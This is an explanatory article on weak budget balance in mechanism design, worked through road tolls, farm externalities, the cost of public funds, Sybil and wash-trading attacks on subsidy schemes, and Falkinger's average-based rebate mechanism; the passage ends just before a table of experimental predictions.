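# Weak budget balance: incentive schemes that change behaviour without losing money

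## What does it mean for an incentive scheme not to lose money?

In economics and game theory, an incentive scheme satisfies weak budget balance when the people or firms taking part together pay in at least as much as they take out, so whoever runs the scheme never has to fund it. Some participants may still receive more than they pay. For example, a city meets the condition if it charges drivers on a crowded street and gives part of the takings to drivers who avoid it. A utility that pays households to switch off at peak hours, and charges nobody, does not meet it because the utility has to fund the payments itself. The condition is part of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested agents' own choices lead to a good result.

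A game specifies a set of agents, the actions open to each, and each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. An equilibrium (here, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Equilibria are often worse for everyone than some other combination would be, and the usual reason is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent does not bear. The designer, meaning whoever sets the rules and holds the money, tries to repair this with transfers. The transfer t_i is the money agent i pays the designer. A toll or tax makes t_i positive and a subsidy or reward makes it negative. (Some textbooks use the opposite sign, which reverses every inequality below.)

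Most of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that agent i's payoff is v_i − t_i, the value it places on the outcome minus the money it pays. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) explains that under this assumption an agent's preference for an outcome cannot depend on its wealth, and the agent does not care what anyone else pays. The book adds the assumption that a unit of money is worth the same to every agent, so a payment from one agent to another leaves the total payoff unchanged. This added assumption is plainly false for drivers with very different incomes, but without it we can infer little about anyone's welfare from a sum of payments.

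### Two roads

Two roads connect two towns, and one unit of drivers has to get from one town to the other. There are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. The first road is short but easily congested, and its delay equals the share of drivers on it. The second is long and wide, and its delay is 1 however many drivers use it. Every driver values a unit of delay at one unit of money. Arthur Pigou published an example of this kind in 1920, and according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), he was probably the first to notice the inefficiency in it.

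The first road's delay can never exceed 1, so no driver has a reason to take the second. Everybody takes the first road, and total delay is 1. If a share x takes the first road and the rest take the second, total delay is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then still have a delay of 1, and the other half save 1/2 each. But this split would not last without intervention, because any driver on the second road would save 1/2 by switching to the first.

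The ratio of the selfish total to the best total, here 4/3, is called the price of anarchy. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) introduces the concept with the same two roads. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that no road network whose delays rise in a straight line with traffic, however large, can have a higher ratio than these two roads do.

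A driver who joins the first road slows each of the x drivers already there. The total harm to them is x per unit of new traffic, which is 1/2 at the best split. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the marginal harm an action does to others, so the Pigouvian toll on the first road is 1/2. The second road has no congestion and needs no toll.

Other prices also produce the best split. Suppose the designer charges a on the first road and b on the second, where a negative charge is a subsidy. When drivers use both roads in equilibrium, the two must cost the same: x + a = 1 + b. The best split, x = 1/2, therefore requires a − b = 1/2. Because behaviour depends only on this difference, raising both charges by the same amount increases the designer's takings without changing the split. Half the drivers pay a and half pay b, so the takings are a/2 + b/2, or a − 1/4.

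| Scheme | Charge on first road | Charge on second road | Delay plus payment, each driver | Designer's net receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Subsidy only | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Toll and subsidy | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) uses the same network and gives the toll of 1/2. Its general formula for roads of this type gives the subsidy of 1/2 on the second road. All three rows have the same traffic and, once the designer's gain or loss is included, the same total cost: 1 − 1/4, 1/2 + 1/4 and 3/4 + 0 all equal 3/4.

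Under the toll alone, the whole improvement goes to the designer, and each driver still bears a cost of 1. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) gives the same warning about marginal-cost charges whose proceeds are never returned to road users. Here the designer can return the proceeds by keeping the toll of 1/2 and paying every driver, on either road, an equal rebate of 1/4. First-road drivers then pay 1/4 net and second-road drivers receive 1/4, which is the same scheme as the third row of the table.

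### The conditions stated formally

A scheme is weakly budget balanced if the transfers sum to at least zero:

Σ t_i ≥ 0

It is strongly budget balanced if they sum to exactly zero:

Σ t_i = 0

A positive sum is a surplus for the designer, and a negative sum is a deficit. On the two roads, any pair of charges that differ by 1/2 produces the best split. The pair is weakly balanced when a is at least 1/4 and strongly balanced when a is exactly 1/4. The subsidy-only scheme is neither weakly nor strongly balanced, though a designer with other income might still have good reason to choose it.

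Balance concerns only the money, and a scheme also needs two other properties to work. One is incentive compatibility, which means that each agent does best by acting as the designer asks. If the designer asks agents for information that only they have, each must do best by reporting it truthfully. All three road schemes are incentive compatible, because at the best split no driver gains by switching. Incentive compatibility is much harder to combine with balance when agents have private information, as we will see with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others.

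The participation constraint, or individual rationality, requires that no agent be worse off inside the scheme than outside it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown distinguish a version that holds on average over what the other agents might be like (ex interim) from a stricter one that holds in every case (ex post). What counts as "outside" matters just as much. If the alternative is a world with no scheme, where each driver bears 1, all three road schemes satisfy the constraint, though the toll only just satisfies it.

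Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents*, use a stricter test: each agent may withdraw alone while everyone else stays in. A lone driver exempt from all charges would take the first road, where the other drivers keep the delay at 1/2, and would bear only 1/2 instead of the 1/2 + a borne inside the scheme. Staying in is worthwhile only if a is zero or less, but weak balance requires a to be at least 1/4. So if drivers may opt out one at a time, no weakly balanced pair of charges that produces the best split can keep them in. Ghavidel and colleagues prove a related impossibility for agents whose costs depend only on their own actions, under their own version of balance. Road tolls avoid this problem because they are compulsory.

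### In every case, or only on average

The designer often sets the rules before knowing the facts. Balance ex post means that the transfers sum to at least zero whatever the facts turn out to be. Balance ex ante requires only that their expected sum be at least zero. Ex post balance implies ex ante balance, but the example of the two roads shows how a scheme can be balanced ex ante and not ex post.

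Suppose the designer sets a toll of 1/4 on the first road and a subsidy of 1/4 on the second before knowing whether 1/2 or 3/2 drivers will turn up, which are equally likely. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that a toll of 1/2 produces the best split at any level of demand, because it stops the first road from ever carrying more than 1/2. The combined scheme does the same, because its charges also differ by 1/2. On a quiet day all the drivers take the first road and the designer collects 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. On a busy day 1/2 take the first road and 1 take the second, so the designer collects 1/8, pays out 1/4 and loses 1/8. The scheme is strongly balanced ex ante because the average is zero, but it runs a deficit on about half of all days, so a designer without reserves or credit could not operate it.

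The standard definitions evaluate transfers at the equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown, for instance, require balance for every possible set of agents' values, but assume that the agents play their equilibrium strategies. Their definition therefore allows for uncertainty about the facts but not about behaviour. This is balance on path, whereas balance off path concerns what happens to the money if some agents do something else.

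With demand back at 1, the combined scheme collects x/4 from the first road and pays (1 − x)/4 on the second. These amounts are equal at x = 1/2. If only a quarter of drivers take the first road, the designer loses 1/8, and if all of them take the second, it loses 1/4. The combined scheme is therefore strongly balanced on path but can run a deficit off path, while the plain toll doesn't lose money at any split.

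*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) requires balance only on path, meaning that its payments for shared resources must sum to zero at the equilibrium. The paper tests these payments on a model of electric-car drivers in Sioux Falls, and also cites an earlier mechanism that stays balanced away from the equilibrium. Balance on path is usually easy to obtain. *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (2015) presents it as a side result, achieved for problems of its type by redistributing the taxes with suitable algebra.

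In one part of their paper, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues impose a much stricter condition, that the planner must not lose money in any feasible flow of traffic, even one that drivers would never choose. On two parallel roads this rules out subsidies, because all the traffic could take the subsidised road. Larger networks can allow subsidies, because a subsidy on one stretch loses no money if every route through it also includes tolls at least as large. For networks with one origin and one destination, where each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of traffic raised to a common power, they prove that suitable tolls always exist. These tolls produce the best flow at every level of demand and never lose money in any feasible flow, though some of them may be negative.

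Another way to keep the designer from losing money out of equilibrium is to let the subsidy depend on the revenue. The designer charges each first-road driver 1/4 and divides the revenue equally among the second-road drivers. At an even split, each second-road driver receives 1/4, as before. At any other split the payments still sum to zero, unless nobody takes the second road, in which case the designer keeps the money. The even split remains the only equilibrium, because more traffic on the first road makes that road slower and raises the subsidy on the second. However, drivers no longer know for certain what the subsidy will be when they set out.

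The two kinds of balance differ most when a scheme relies on a threat or a promise. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe contracts in which agents agree on a course of action and a central party fines anyone who departs from it. In equilibrium nobody departs, so nobody pays a fine and the scheme is strongly balanced. If the designer instead promises a reward that nobody collects in equilibrium, the scheme is still strongly balanced there, but a mistake by the agents costs the designer money.

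### What goes into the account

Authors use "budget balance" differently. Roth (2025), in his lecture *Auction Design*, uses the heading "Budget Balance" for the no-deficit condition, which is the weak one. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) distinguishes budget balance from running no deficit, and gives "weak budget balance" as one name for the latter. *Classic Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter, defines budget balance as a sum of exactly zero and, a page later, ex post budget balance as a non-negative sum. A theorem about "budget-balanced" schemes may therefore guarantee much more or much less than a reader assumes, and only the definition shows whether the sum must be exactly zero or just non-negative.

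The budget requirement also depends on who owns the good. *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet* (2014) describes two problems. In one, an outside seller provides the good and receives the agents' payments, so a positive sum is natural. In the other, the agents jointly own the good and no outsider has a claim on the money, so the payments must sum to zero.

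*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) requires buyers to pay, in expectation, at least as much as the seller receives. Giving any money left over to the seller would make the seller better off and no buyer worse off, so every mechanism on the efficient frontier is strongly balanced, meaning that the buyers' expected payments equal the seller's expected receipts.

In other settings, the payments must cover a cost. *Incentives-Based Mechanism for Efficient Demand Response Programs* (Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano, 2014) studies electricity customers and calls a scheme balanced when their payments equal the cost of generating the power. Simple average-cost pricing is balanced in this sense. The paper adds rewards to stop customers from overusing power. These rewards never total less than zero, and they total exactly zero when all customers consume the same amount. Otherwise the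 system needs an outside subsidy. Customers may pay a large net amount and the scheme can still run a deficit, because generating the power costs more than they pay. Likewise, if a road cost 1/3 to maintain, the toll in the table would leave its operator short, because the transfers sum to only 1/4.

Ghavidel and colleagues instead give the operator its own cost function and require the transfers to at least cover its excess cost, the amount by which the agents' actual behaviour leaves the operator worse off than its ideal. If the operator's cost is total delay, the excess is zero when a scheme achieves the best split, so this requirement makes a difference only when a scheme falls short of that split. For example, a toll of 1/16 on the first road with a subsidy of 3/16 on the second puts three quarters of the drivers on the first road. Receipts and payouts are both 3/64, so the transfers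 balance. However, total delay is 13/16, which is 1/16 above the minimum, so the scheme loses money by the standard of Ghavidel and colleagues.

An operator with a stake in the outcome can also count its savings. The subsidy-only scheme costs 1/4 and cuts total delay by 1/4, so a firm that paid all these drivers by the hour would break even, although its payments to them fail weak budget balance. Unless stated otherwise, weak budget balance below refers only to the total money passing between the agents and the designer at the equilibrium, and excludes any savings or production costs.

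### Balance and a spending cap

A designer with a fixed budget faces a different constraint. Total payments must not exceed some amount B, which computer scientists call budget feasibility. Typically, a buyer with a grant procures work from sellers whose costs are private. The buyer collects nothing from the sellers, so it could not buy anything under weak balance. In the two-road example, the subsidy-only scheme stays within a budget of 1/4 but still runs a deficit of 1/4.

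A balanced scheme can also exceed a spending cap. The combined toll and subsidy takes in 1/8 and pays out a gross 1/8. An agency allowed to spend only 1/10, with no right to spend its own receipts, could not run it.

Limits on the size of individual charges and subsidies are another, separate restriction. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) studies such limits. Limits on subsidies restrict what the operator may owe, and limits on tolls keep users from abandoning the network. If no single charge or subsidy on the two roads may exceed 1/4, neither the toll-only nor the subsidy-only scheme is allowed, and the only pair that still produces the best split is the toll and subsidy of 1/4 each.

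## Why should a designer refuse to run a deficit, and when should it accept one?

The simplest reason to refuse a deficit is that the designer has no money to cover it. A housing cooperative or a trade association can pass money between its members, but it may have none of its own to add. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume balance for this reason in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, where the regulator is purely a go-between and can neither bring in outside capital nor take any out. If such a designer promises to pay out more than it collects, somebody goes unpaid, and agents who foresee this will stop responding to the promise.

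This argument applies only to designers who are short of money. A government can nearly always find the funds, and a firm with reserves can lose a little every year for a long time. Designers who can fund a deficit have to consider what it would achieve, how much it would cost to raise the money, and who the payments would attract.

### What a voluntary scheme can do without outside money

Refusing a deficit rules out some worthwhile schemes altogether. To see which, compare agent i's payoff before transfers, v_i, with b_i, its payoff with no scheme. If joining is voluntary, the participation constraint requires

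v_i − t_i ≥ b_i

Adding this up over all the agents gives

Σ v_i ≥ Σ b_i + Σ t_i

Weak balance makes the last sum at least zero, so Σ v_i ≥ Σ b_i, which means the agents' total payoff before transfers must not fall. Yan and colleagues prove this for transfers that sum to exactly zero. The same addition works when the designer keeps a surplus, but the surplus then comes out of the agents' gain.

Two farms share a river. The upstream farm earns 130 if it fertilises heavily and 100 if it does not. The downstream farm earns 100 with clean water, but runoff from heavy fertilising costs it 50. Without a scheme, the upstream farm fertilises heavily and the two earn 130 + 50 = 180. If it stopped, they would earn 100 + 100 = 200. So the designer charges the downstream farm 40 and pays the upstream farm 40 to stop. The downstream farm ends up with 60 and the upstream farm with 140, each 10 more than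 before, and the transfers sum to zero. Any payment between 30 and 50 would leave neither farm worse off.

Now suppose the runoff misses the downstream farm and flows into a lake, where it costs a fishing village 50. Together, the farms earn 230 with heavy fertilising and 200 without it. Stopping is still worthwhile overall, because the village would gain 50 and the upstream farm would lose only 30. But the upstream farm will not stop for less than 30, and the downstream farm has no reason to pay. Any voluntary scheme that includes only the farms must run a deficit of at least 30 to stop the heavy fertilising.

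More generally, a designer who can lose at most D can persuade the agents to accept a fall of at most D in their total payoff. The designer of the lake scheme could avoid the deficit by including the village and charging it 40, so that the harm falls within the group. The designer could also make participation compulsory. A charge of 50 on heavy fertilising would make the upstream farm stop, so nobody would pay the charge, but the farm would bear the whole loss of 30.

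The accounting also works in reverse. If the agents' total payoff rises by G, the designer can compensate each agent for its loss, or charge it for its gain, and then share out G:

t_i = v_i − b_i − η_i G

Here the shares η_i are non-negative and sum to one. For the first pair of farms, G is 20, and equal shares give the transfers of −40 and 40 above. These transfers determine how much each farm pays or receives, but the scheme must also make the desired actions an equilibrium. Yan and colleagues show that a regulator can do both with three or more agents, smooth and suitably curved payoffs, and visible actions. The accounting limit is then the only restriction on the outcome it can choose. With two agents the regulator has less choice, because whatever one pays the other receives, and the outcome must meet a further condition.

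The limit is tighter if an agent can leave while everyone else stays, because b_i is then whatever the agent would get by leaving. This explains the impossibility result of Ghavidel and colleagues for agents whose costs depend only on their own actions. Such an agent can always leave and choose the action that suits it best, so it will never join a scheme that makes it pay to choose a different one.

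When agents' costs are linked, a scheme can make participation worthwhile for everyone without running a deficit. Ghavidel and colleagues give an example in which two agents' combined cost falls by 2, and the operator keeps 1/2 while leaving both better off than if they had opted out. The example is fragile, though, because the second agent is indifferent between all its actions at the equilibrium.

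### What a deficit costs

A government could pay the upstream farm to protect the lake, but it would have to raise the money. Taxes lead people to work less or rearrange their affairs, which leaves them worse off and brings the government nothing. When the government raises one more unit of revenue, society gives up 1 + λ units. This total is the cost of public funds, and λ is the shadow cost of public funds. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made λ central to their theory of procurement and regulation.

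Suppose a scheme changes the agents' total payoff before transfers by V, benefits outsiders by E and runs a deficit of D. The agents gain V + D, the outsiders gain E and taxpayers lose (1 + λ)D. The total is

V + D + E − (1 + λ)D = V + E − λD

The payment itself cancels out, so the deficit adds only the extra cost of raising the money. For the lake, V is −30, E is 50 and D is 30, so the net gain is 20 − 30λ. The government should accept the deficit if λ is below 2/3.

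If the farm bargains the payment up to 40, the gain falls to 20 − 40λ. The extra 10 goes to the farm, so it is not wasted, but raising it costs taxpayers 10λ more than the farm receives. For this reason, in Laffont and Tirole's theory, a higher cost of funds makes it more important to limit suppliers' profits, even if that weakens their incentive to cut costs (Jacobs 2018, *The marginal cost of public funds is one*).

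Weak budget balance is a much cruder rule. It forbids any deficit, however small, and places no value on a surplus. With a shadow cost, a deficit has a finite price, and a surplus is valuable because it can replace other taxes. That value may tempt a designer to overcharge. For a private designer, the interest on a loan or the return on some other investment takes the place of λ.

### Estimates, and the argument that the cost is one

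Estimates of the cost of public funds differ partly because economists define it differently. One approach measures the revenue that would still be lost through changes in behaviour if taxpayers were compensated for the tax. In Jacobs's version, this loss, called the marginal excess burden, is t/(1 − t) times an elasticity, where t is the tax rate. The elasticity is the percentage by which compensated taxpayers' earnings fall when their take-home pay per hour falls by 1%. For example, if the tax rate were 40% and the elasticity 0.3, the burden would be 0.2 and the cost of funds would be 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

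The other main approach leaves out the compensation, so the tax also makes people poorer, which tends to make them work more. If this lowers the elasticity to 0.1, the cost is only about 1.07, and if people end up working more overall, it is below 1. The two approaches can therefore give quite different costs for the same tax, so a figure is of little use without its definition.

Analysts often just add a standard mark-up. In an evaluation of the Perry Preschool Program cited by Jacobs, James Heckman and colleagues added 50 cents for every dollar spent. In *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change*, Hahn, Hendren and colleagues (2024) instead compare what a tax rise costs taxpayers with what the government receives once they have adjusted, and report estimates that depend on who pays. Raising a dollar costs taxpayers around $1 if it comes from people with the lowest incomes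 and generally $1.50 to $2 if it comes from those with the highest, though recent evidence on how strongly incomes respond could put the cost above $2.

Jacobs argues that the cost is exactly one if the government has set its taxes optimally. A government can always raise money without distorting anyone's choices, by cutting a benefit that everyone receives equally. In his model, the only reason to tax income instead is to redistribute it. The cost of funds for an income tax is therefore

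(1 − ξ)/(1 − MEB)

where MEB is the marginal excess burden and ξ is the value of the redistribution, both as fractions of taxed income. An optimising government raises the tax until the two are equal, and the ratio is then 1. With a burden of 0.2, a redistributive gain of 0.2 gives a cost of 1 instead of 1.25. If the tax is lower than it should be and the gain is still 0.3, the cost is 0.875.

On this view, a government with a well-designed tax system should accept a deficit whenever a scheme's benefits exceed its real costs, so the lake scheme is worth the full 20. Taxes still do harm, but a good government gets something of equal value in return. The argument is much less useful to someone who thinks existing taxes are far from optimal, or who disagrees with the government about redistribution.

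According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, the argument laid the scientific foundation for a Dutch decision in 2017 not to add a correction for tax distortions to official cost-benefit analyses. (Jacobs sat on the working group that advised on the decision.) A Statistics Norway discussion paper, *Is the marginal cost of public funds equal to one?*, disputes part of his case for replacing the standard definition. Jacobs holds that the standard measure depends on which good is left untaxed, and the discussion paper finds that it does not. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, also arrive at a cost of one, but for a perfect market economy, before they introduce distorting taxes.

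### Judging a subsidy together with the tax that funds it

Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser's approach avoids the need for a single cost of funds. They calculate the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) for each policy separately:

MVPF = benefits to individuals / net cost to the government

The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is what people gain per dollar spent on a subsidy, or lose per dollar raised by a tax, so a low MVPF is good for a tax. Using a tax to fund a subsidy is worthwhile if the subsidy has the higher MVPF, provided that a dollar is worth the same to the people who gain and the people who lose.

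Hahn and colleagues apply this method to 96 climate-related tax and spending policies, most of them American. Tax credits for producing wind power have an MVPF of 5.87, electric-car subsidies about 1.4 and appliance rebates about 1.16. Gasoline taxes have an MVPF of 0.67, because they reduce pollution as well as raising money. Each dollar raised from gasoline taxes and spent on wind credits brings a net gain of $5.20. The wind figure relies on the assumption that building more turbines now makes later ones cheaper, and without that assumption it falls to 3.85. The MVPFs also depend on the value placed on carbon emissions ($193 per ton in 2020), but clean-electricity production credits rank above other consumer subsidies across a wide range of values.

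The wind credit alone violates weak balance, but a scheme that combines it with enough gasoline tax does not, so whether there is a deficit depends on what the designer counts as part of the scheme. The table applies the different costs of funds to the lake example, where the net gain from paying the farm 30 is 50 minus 30 times the cost of raising one unit.

| Cost of raising one unit | Where the figure comes from | Net gain |
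|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Gasoline taxes, from Hahn and colleagues | 30 |
| 1 | Optimal tax system, from Jacobs | 20 |
| 1.5 | Mark-up of 50 cents per dollar | 5 |
| 2 | Upper end of the usual range for high incomes | −10 |

However, a subsidy can look better than it is when it is paired with a tax that has a low social cost. Appliance rebates funded by gasoline taxes bring a net gain of about $0.49 per dollar. Using the same revenue to cut a tax that costs society $1.50 per dollar raised would bring a gain of $0.83. The gasoline tax is worth raising in either case, so the designer should compare the rebate with the best other use of the revenue.

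### Fake participants and collusion

These calculations assume that the money goes to the intended people, but a scheme that pays out more than it takes in also attracts people who join only to collect. One person may also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists research on false names in settings including auctions, voting, file-sharing networks and promotional rewards.

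Quadratic funding shows how such an attack works. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl propose this way to pay for public projects in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a matching fund pays the difference between that amount and the contributions. If four people give $1 each, the project gets $16, but if one person gives $4, it gets only $4. To limit the deficit, the designer can pay a fraction α of the quadratic amount plus a fraction 1 − α of the contributions.

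Suppose α is 0.1. A fraudster registers a project that pays into her own bank account, then gives it $1 from each of 20 accounts she has opened under false names. The quadratic part pays 0.1 × 20² = $40, and the plain part returns 0.9 × $20 = $18. She has put in $20 and receives $58, so she takes $38 from the matching fund. With $1,000 from each account she would take $38,000, if the fund had that much.

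Under Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's formula, the fraud makes a profit with only two identities, since $1 from each brings back $2.20. They conclude that it needs at least 1/α identities, here ten, because they count only the $40.

Real people can also collude. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two contributors each have an amount c and split it evenly between their own project and the other's. With full matching, each project receives 2c, so each contributor gains c. If one breaks the agreement, the other loses c/2.

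Larger groups have more trouble keeping their members from cheating. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl describe a cartel of 100 people who give $1,000 each and share the proceeds. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout. A fraudster with 100 false names doesn't have this problem because she controls all of them.

Procurement auctions are also vulnerable to bidders who pose as several sellers. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism pays each winning seller its bid plus the amount its presence saves the buyer. In an example from *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017), a buyer needs 800 megawatts of power and one seller can provide it for $600. Suppose a rival's true cost is $700. If both bid honestly, the rival loses and the buyer pays $700. But the rival can enter as two sellers, each offering 400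 megawatts for nothing. If either one dropped out, the buyer would have to take the $600 offer, so the mechanism pays each false identity $600. The rival collects $1,200 for power that costs it $700 to produce.

Some schemes reward an activity that participants can fake by dealing with themselves. Several markets for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership recorded on a public ledger) paid traders in the market's own tokens. On LooksRare and X2Y2, each trader's share of the daily tokens equalled its share of trading volume. A trader could therefore earn tokens by selling an NFT back and forth between two of its own accounts (wash trading), and lose only the fees. If the daily rewards are worth R and the fee is a fraction f of each sale, wash trading is profitable until total volume reaches R/f, leaving aside other costs. With rewards worth $100,000 and LooksRare's fee of 2%, that is $5 million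 a day, however little genuine trade there is. At that volume the fees equal the rewards, so the market breaks even on the scheme, but most of the trades it has rewarded are fake.

Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets*, searched 25 million transactions for circular trading. They classed 22.1% of trades on LooksRare and 20.6% on X2Y2, which paid rewards, as wash trades, against 0.5% and 9.0% on two markets they list as paying no rewards. By value, the shares were 94.5% and 84.2% on the markets with rewards, and 25.1% and 29.9% on those without. The trade counts are safer to compare than the values, because the paper gives one market's volume as 37 billion ether, about 300 times all the ether in existence. As LooksRare reduced its rewards during 2022, the wash-traded share of its volume fell from 98.2% to 69.5%. The four markets also differ in fees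 and users, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rewards, but the pattern is what we would expect if rewards encouraged wash trading.

The prospect of a reward may be enough to encourage wash trading. The firm Chaos Labs estimated that such trading probably made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market on Polymarket, a betting exchange (Fortune, 2024). Polymarket had reportedly considered issuing a token, and crypto projects often give out tokens based on users' past activity.

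Under weak balance, the transfers sum to at least zero whatever anyone does, so participants as a group cannot use these attacks to take money from the designer. But they can still take it from one another. In the two-road scheme that divides toll revenue among second-road drivers, someone could register imaginary drivers on that road and collect money meant for the real ones. To prevent this, a scheme needs the stronger property that no set of accounts one person might control can take out more than it puts in without doing something useful.

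*Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) describes a system in which newcomers start with no money and earn it by doing work for others. A false identity must therefore do as much work as an honest user to earn the same amount. False identities can still bring indirect advantages, such as a better chance of being chosen to make a request.

A designer that accepts a deficit therefore needs other defences, and these have drawbacks. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that receive a lot of money, and penalties much larger than the fraud. They also suggest keeping α low, but they estimate that at an α of 0.1, funding for a widely supported project stops when another dollar would still be worth about $10 to the community.

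Karaca and colleagues propose auction payment rules that make false identities unprofitable, but these rules no longer guarantee that honest bidding is best. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) also points out that no mechanism can stop all the bidders from raising their prices together. The lake scheme is easier to protect against false identities because inventing a second farm takes land as well as a name, though the real farm could still exaggerate how much fertiliser it had planned to use.

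## Can a balanced scheme correct behaviour when each agent's actions are visible?

A designer who can see what each agent does can tax harmful actions and return all the money without weakening anyone's incentive, as long as no agent's rebate depends on its own behaviour. On the two roads, an equal rebate met this condition because no single driver affected the revenue. In a small group, each agent pays a noticeable part of the revenue, so it matters how the designer returns it.

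### Returning the revenue

Four farms pump water from the same underground reservoir. A farm that pumps x units earns 10x − x²/2 from its crops, but every unit any farm pumps lowers the water level, which costs each of the four farms 1. At x units, pumping slightly more earns a farm 10 − x per unit and costs it 1 per unit, so each farm pumps 9 units. Each is left with 90 − 40.5 − 36 = 13.5.

Every extra unit also costs the other three farms 3 in total, so the Pigouvian tax is 3 per unit. If the farms took this cost into account, each would stop at 6 units and end up with 60 − 18 − 24 = 18.

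Suppose the designer charges this tax and splits all the revenue equally among the farms. A farm that pumps one more unit pays 3 but gets 0.75 back, so its net tax on that unit is 2.25, and it pumps 6.75 units instead of 6. With n agents, an equal split multiplies the effective tax by (n − 1)/n, so each agent faces half the intended tax when there are two agents and 99.9% of it when there are a thousand.

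To avoid this, the designer can give each agent the average of what the others paid. With a tax rate of τ, agent i's transfer is

t_i = τx_i − (τ/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} x_j

Agent j pays a charge of τx_j, which is split equally among the rebates of the other n − 1 agents, adding τx_j/(n − 1) to each. The transfers therefore sum to zero whatever the agents do, even off the equilibrium path. An agent's rebate does not depend on its own action, so each additional unit costs the agent the full τ.

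An equal split can achieve the same thing if the designer raises the rate to τn/(n − 1), which is 4 for the farms. The two schemes are in fact identical, because

(τn/(n − 1)) (x_i − X/n) = τx_i − (τ/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} x_j

where X is the sum of all the actions. If some farms' pumping does more harm than others', each farm can have its own tax rate and still receive the average of the others' payments, and the total remains zero.

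For these four farms, each unit that a neighbour pumps costs a farm 1 and raises its rebate by 1. The farm's payoff after transfers is therefore 6x − x²/2, which depends only on its own pumping, x, and it does best to pump 6 units whatever its neighbours do. The rebate offsets the harm exactly only because the harm falls evenly. A farm with a shallow well might lose 2 for every unit its neighbours pump and still get back only the average.

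### Rewarding contributions above the average

The same idea can encourage people to pay for a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Person i has an income y_i, contributes g_i and keeps c_i for private use. Let m_i be the private consumption that person i would give up for one more unit of the public good. Left alone, people contribute until m_i = 1, because a unit costs them 1 and they ignore its value to others. At the efficient level, which is higher, the last unit's value to the whole group equals its cost, so the m_i sum to 1.

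Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposes that the government reward people who contribute more than the average and penalise those who contribute less. If we measure the average over the other people, the transfer is

t_i = −β(g_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} g_j)

This is the balanced tax with its sign reversed, so it also sums to zero whatever people contribute.

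A contribution of 1 now costs the contributor only 1 − β, so people contribute until m_i = 1 − β. If everyone contributes something, the m_i sum to n(1 − β). This equals 1 when

β = (n − 1)/n

For four people the rate is 3/4. The designer needs to know how many people there are, but not how much they value the public good. A Pigouvian subsidy normally requires the designer to measure the benefit to others. Here the designer knows what a unit costs, and at the efficient level the last unit's total benefit equals its cost. The scheme gives each person 1/n of that benefit, so the rest of the group gets (n − 1)/n.

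The rate has to stop just short of (n − 1)/n, however. At exactly that rate, person i's private consumption works out as

c_i = y_i − G/n

where G is the total contribution. Everyone then pays an equal share of the total no matter who contributed it. For identical people, any division of the right total is an equilibrium, so nobody knows how much to give. Slightly below that rate the equilibrium is unique and almost efficient.

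Falkinger stresses that his scheme works even if people take the government's budget constraint into account. Under an ordinary subsidy with the bill split equally, people who contribute more also raise their own taxes, and if they realise this, the subsidy influences them less. Splitting the tax revenue equally weakened the farms' incentives in the same way. Falkinger's scheme includes the bill in each person's reward or penalty, so they have no further tax to anticipate.

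The argument depends on everyone contributing something but not everything. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, point out that it fails when payoffs are linear, such as M_i c_i + G with M_i above 1. Each person then gives either nothing or everything, and gives everything only if β is above (M_i − 1)/M_i. Bracht and colleagues conclude that the designer must know the M_i. But a rate of (n − 1)/n is high enough whenever every M_i is below n, so the designer needs to know them only to set a lower rate.

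### Testing the scheme in the laboratory

In *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000) ran a series of experiments comparing the scheme with a control treatment. They varied the group size and the payoffs, and used linear payoffs in three of the treatments with the scheme.

One pair of treatments was a more demanding test of the theory, because the theory predicted contributions between the two extremes. Each member of a group of four had 50 points, and received 5c − c²/20 from the c points they kept plus 1 for every point that anyone in the group contributed. The scheme used a rate of 2/3, just below the critical 3/4. The first two rows of the table show the predictions given by Bracht and colleagues, and the third shows the efficient outcome, which follows from the same payoffs.

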